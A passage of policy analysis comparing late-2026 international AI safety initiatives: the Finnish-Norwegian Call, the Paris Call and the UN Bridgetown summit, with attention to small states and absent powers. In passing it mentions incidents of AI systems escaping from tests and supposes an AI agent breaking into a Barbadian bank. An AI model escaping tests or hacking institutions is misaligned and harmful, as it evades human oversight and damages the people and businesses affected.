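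The demand for an institution is the most ambitious. The Paris summit's statement had dropped thresholds in 2025, but these leaders wanted governments to meet when a model crosses one. However, they did not define any thresholds, and a meeting would not by itself stop a release.

Twenty states and the European Commission signed at the launch. The signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Moldova and Singapore, as well as larger countries such as Germany, Canada and Türkiye. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, also signed. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did France, as Le Monde Informatique noted in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

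Published counts differ slightly. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister had both signed. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues. Those states make up about a sixth of the UN's members, and gathering their signatures did not require a conference.

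### What governments and companies promised in Paris

On 9 November, President Macron hosted a discussion on AI safety at the Élysée Palace. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers took part, many by video. Both governments and AI companies signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), governments, researchers and developers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents.

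Developers made further promises of their own:

- They will disclose what their models can do, where the models fall short and what risks they know of.
- They will support tests by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will build ways to restrict, pause or shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.

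Governments promised less on their own. They recognized that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but the only firm commitment they made alone was to give whistleblowers safe and confidential channels.

The shutdown promise covers internal use, which matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 began inside developers' own tests. But it does not specify when a company must shut anything down. At Seoul, companies had at least promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below limits they set themselves.

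The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Suppose two companies find that their new models can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. One delays its release, and the other goes ahead with extra monitoring. If both disclose the risk and let outsiders test the models, both have probably kept their promises under the Paris Call, unless a national authority has a standard that forbids the release.

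The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta had already accepted independent audits in September's White House accord, covered in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). This suggests that they did not object to outside checks as such, but the two texts differ in other ways.

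The list of signatories grew quickly, and governments published different versions of it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, the Dutch government's version added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list. Macron gave the highest figures in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

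| Date in November 2026 | Source | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Prime Minister of Canada | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | Government.nl | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | Global Issues | 17 | 10 |
| 23 | Macron, in allAfrica | 18 | 11 |

The wording varies too. Both the Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas where results are urgently needed. The Canadian version leaves it out, perhaps because it reproduces an earlier draft.

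### The Bridgetown summit

On 31 October, Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) reported that Barbados would host the summit on 23 November. Other governments may have heard before the Barbadian public did, but the organizers clearly worked fast. The UN expected about 150 participants at the partly online meeting, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. In *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 谭 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that more than 250 people from governments, technology companies, testing institutes, universities and civil society took part.

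Governments did not negotiate a text, and UN officials had said beforehand that they planned only calls to action and pledges. The result was the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, a request for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Because no government had to accept every line, we can't tell which governments would defend these ideas in a negotiation.

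UN Secretary-General Guterres used the summit to ask member states for a common framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include:

- shared safety measures and clear standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice.

He asked governments to develop it within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted it to be globally inclusive, with international oversight to keep the technology under human control.

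His envoy Amandeep Singh Gill had described the framework in milder terms three days earlier, telling reporters that it was neither a treaty nor regulation and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. This could help a small ministry that has to write testing rules from scratch. It seems less likely to provide independent oversight, because an overseer needs access to models and somebody has to make the developers grant it.

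Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) describes Guterres as increasingly vocal about AI as his term ends. He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may have other priorities. Governments can still discuss the request at the second UN Dialogue and the review of the Global Digital Compact, which both fall within the year.

Barbados, the host, wanted more than a framework. According to allAfrica, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed with an interviewer that an AI company should pay when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government needs a "kill switch" to stop using a company's models at once in an emergency, and added that this should be a condition of the sale.

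Access to AI was the other main subject. The day before, the UN's scientific panel had warned in a brief that models work far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and in Caribbean creoles. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that it also needed to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft would profit from that, though many governments there want the same thing.

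### The three texts side by side

The Bridgetown column combines Guterres's proposal with what participants asked for.

| Subject | Finnish and Norwegian Call | Paris Call | Bridgetown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release | Common standards and methods, but no explicit duty to test before release | Guterres: common approaches, and more capacity to test models in local conditions |
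| Independent evaluation | Qualified evaluators get enough access | Accepted in principle; developers support it "where appropriate" | Guterres: independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models |
| Incident reporting | Shared reports of serious incidents | Matching categories, rapid alerts and early warning signs | Guterres: more openness about serious incidents and near misses |
| Access for poorer countries | Expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Evaluation methods and results that more regions can use | Participants: shared regional computing and more investment |
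| International institution | UN members explore creating one | None, though signatories may explore a mechanism for cooperation on incidents | Guterres: a framework with independent oversight, its form still open |

The Paris Call lists the Finnish and Norwegian text among its foundations, next to the G7's Hiroshima process and the companies' commitments at Seoul. France, Japan and Britain, which had not signed that text in September, therefore accepted a document that credits an initiative by two much smaller countries. Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the Bridgetown summit had also heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. She had an interest in saying so, but participants at Bridgetown did urge support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under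 human control, almost certainly the Finnish and Norwegian one.

Mentioning an earlier text does not prove that it had influence. Independent evaluation and incident reporting appear in all three columns, but companies and G7 governments had already accepted versions of both in 2023 and 2024. Finland and Norway's most distinctive idea, an institution that brings states together when a model crosses a threshold, does not appear in the Paris Call. Guterres kept the idea of oversight, but reports of his proposal mention no thresholds.

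The wording on testing also became weaker in Paris. The September text called for mandatory testing before release, and the November text has no equivalent sentence, most likely because Macron wanted companies to sign. Leaders can demand more of companies that don't have to sign, since those that do will look for qualifications such as "where appropriate". In exchange, Macron got direct promises from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which Finland and Norway had not obtained.

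Help for poorer countries, by contrast, became more concrete. In September it meant expertise and evaluations, and by Bridgetown it included computing power and money. The change probably reflects who was hosting, and it also fits what governments had ranked first in the UN's consultation before the Geneva Dialogue.

### Why two small governments could start this

Stubb and Støre's open letter needed only the agreement of those who signed it, and any leader who disliked it could ignore it. In a body that works by consensus, they would have had to get frontier safety onto the agenda and then keep a sentence on mandatory testing through several rounds of objections. A single American or Chinese refusal could have removed that sentence.

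Signing also took little staff time. The ministry in the earlier example, which has two digital officials and needed 32 working days a year for the UN Dialogue, could probably read the 240-word text, check it against existing policy and get the leader's approval in two or three days. But a government that signs a finished text doesn't get to shape it. The signatures are evidence that governments adopted the text, but it isn't publicly known whether Kenya or Moldova, for example, changed any of the wording before the launch.

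The leaders' standing probably helped. A president or prime minister can ask another directly, and 32 governments are more likely to answer such a request than a letter from a junior official. The General Assembly also brought most of the leaders to one city, where journalists were already present.

Finally, the summer's incidents gave leaders a reason to sign. A year earlier, a warning about AI systems escaping from tests would have sounded speculative to many of them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the Call two days before he disclosed the break-in at his government's health database. Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported that Guterres warned the same week against a "race to the bottom on AI safety". If the incidents mattered most, the initiative may be hard to repeat in a year with fewer of them.

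### Rich small states and poor ones

Finland and Norway have only five to six million people each, but they are rich and have experienced foreign ministries. Their success shows that a state can start an initiative without a large market or a leading AI developer, but it is much weaker evidence that states short of staff can do the same.

Fifteen of the 20 launch states are rich. The other five, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye, are middle-income, and no low-income country signed at the start. Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, was on the Dutch list of Paris signatories a day after the meeting. But only five of the September launch states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) were on that list, so the early supporters in Paris were not simply the same coalition.

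Barbados is an unusual case. It has fewer than 300,000 people and lacks Norway's diplomatic resources, though it is richer than most developing countries. UN staff could share the work of hosting, and Mottley was already well known for her campaign to reform development finance. A poorer country with a less prominent leader might still manage with the same help, but none has tried.

The gap between rich and poor small states should widen after the signing. Norway will chair Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, and Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that frontier AI safety will be its main focus. Norwegian officials can therefore spend a year turning parts of the Paris Call into joint work with neighbours that have similar laws and budgets. Britain, which signed the Call, wants to take international AI norms to the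 G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), but Sierra Leone and Moldova are not G20 members.

Even a useful promise can take up much of a small ministry's time. Suppose the rapid alerts in the Paris Call became a working system that sent three warnings a week, and an official needed half a day to judge whether each one mattered locally. That would take 78 days a year, more than half of the 147 days that the ministry with two officials has for all its AI work. Norway could pass the alerts to specialists, but most low-income countries have no incident response team to receive them.

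Many officials would also have little experience with AI. Guterres said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, since many of them must have adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but it suggests how new AI is to their diplomats.

### What is missing without Washington and Beijing

Some leading developers joined the Paris Call even though their government had not signed it. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute reviewed in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral were on the first lists of signatories, while Google, Meta, xAI and the three Chinese companies were not. A competitor that made no promise can release a model that a signatory would have held back. This gives the signatory a reason to weaken its own promise, as several companies had already done with their promises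 to pause.

The signatories' duties also depend partly on absent governments. The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the most obvious authority is American, and its tests of unreleased models are voluntary. If the federal government sets no binding standard, this promise adds little in the United States beyond what state laws already require.

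The institution that Finland and Norway want would have the same problem. It could convene governments after a model crossed a threshold only if someone reported the crossing. Developers find out first, and their home governments may be next. A verification team would then need access to offices and data centres that are mostly in the United States and China, and neither government has offered it.

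The states that did sign still have some leverage. Eight of the 20 launch states belong to the EU, which already has binding rules for frontier developers. Macron argued at Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access. If the whole EU adopted that condition, Google and Meta would have to take it seriously. It would also make a voluntary text mandatory for companies, and the governments that drafted the text would gain most of the influence.

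Barbados cannot do this alone, because its market matters to few developers. Mottley's kill switch may be more realistic, since a right to stop using a product costs the seller little. But it would only help with models that Barbados has bought. Suppose an agent running in an American data centre breaks into a bank in Bridgetown and steals $5 million. Cutting off local customers would not stop the agent. Only the developer or the American authorities could shut it down. A Barbadian court could order the developer to pay, but if the company had no property on the island, the bank would probably need an American court to collect the money.
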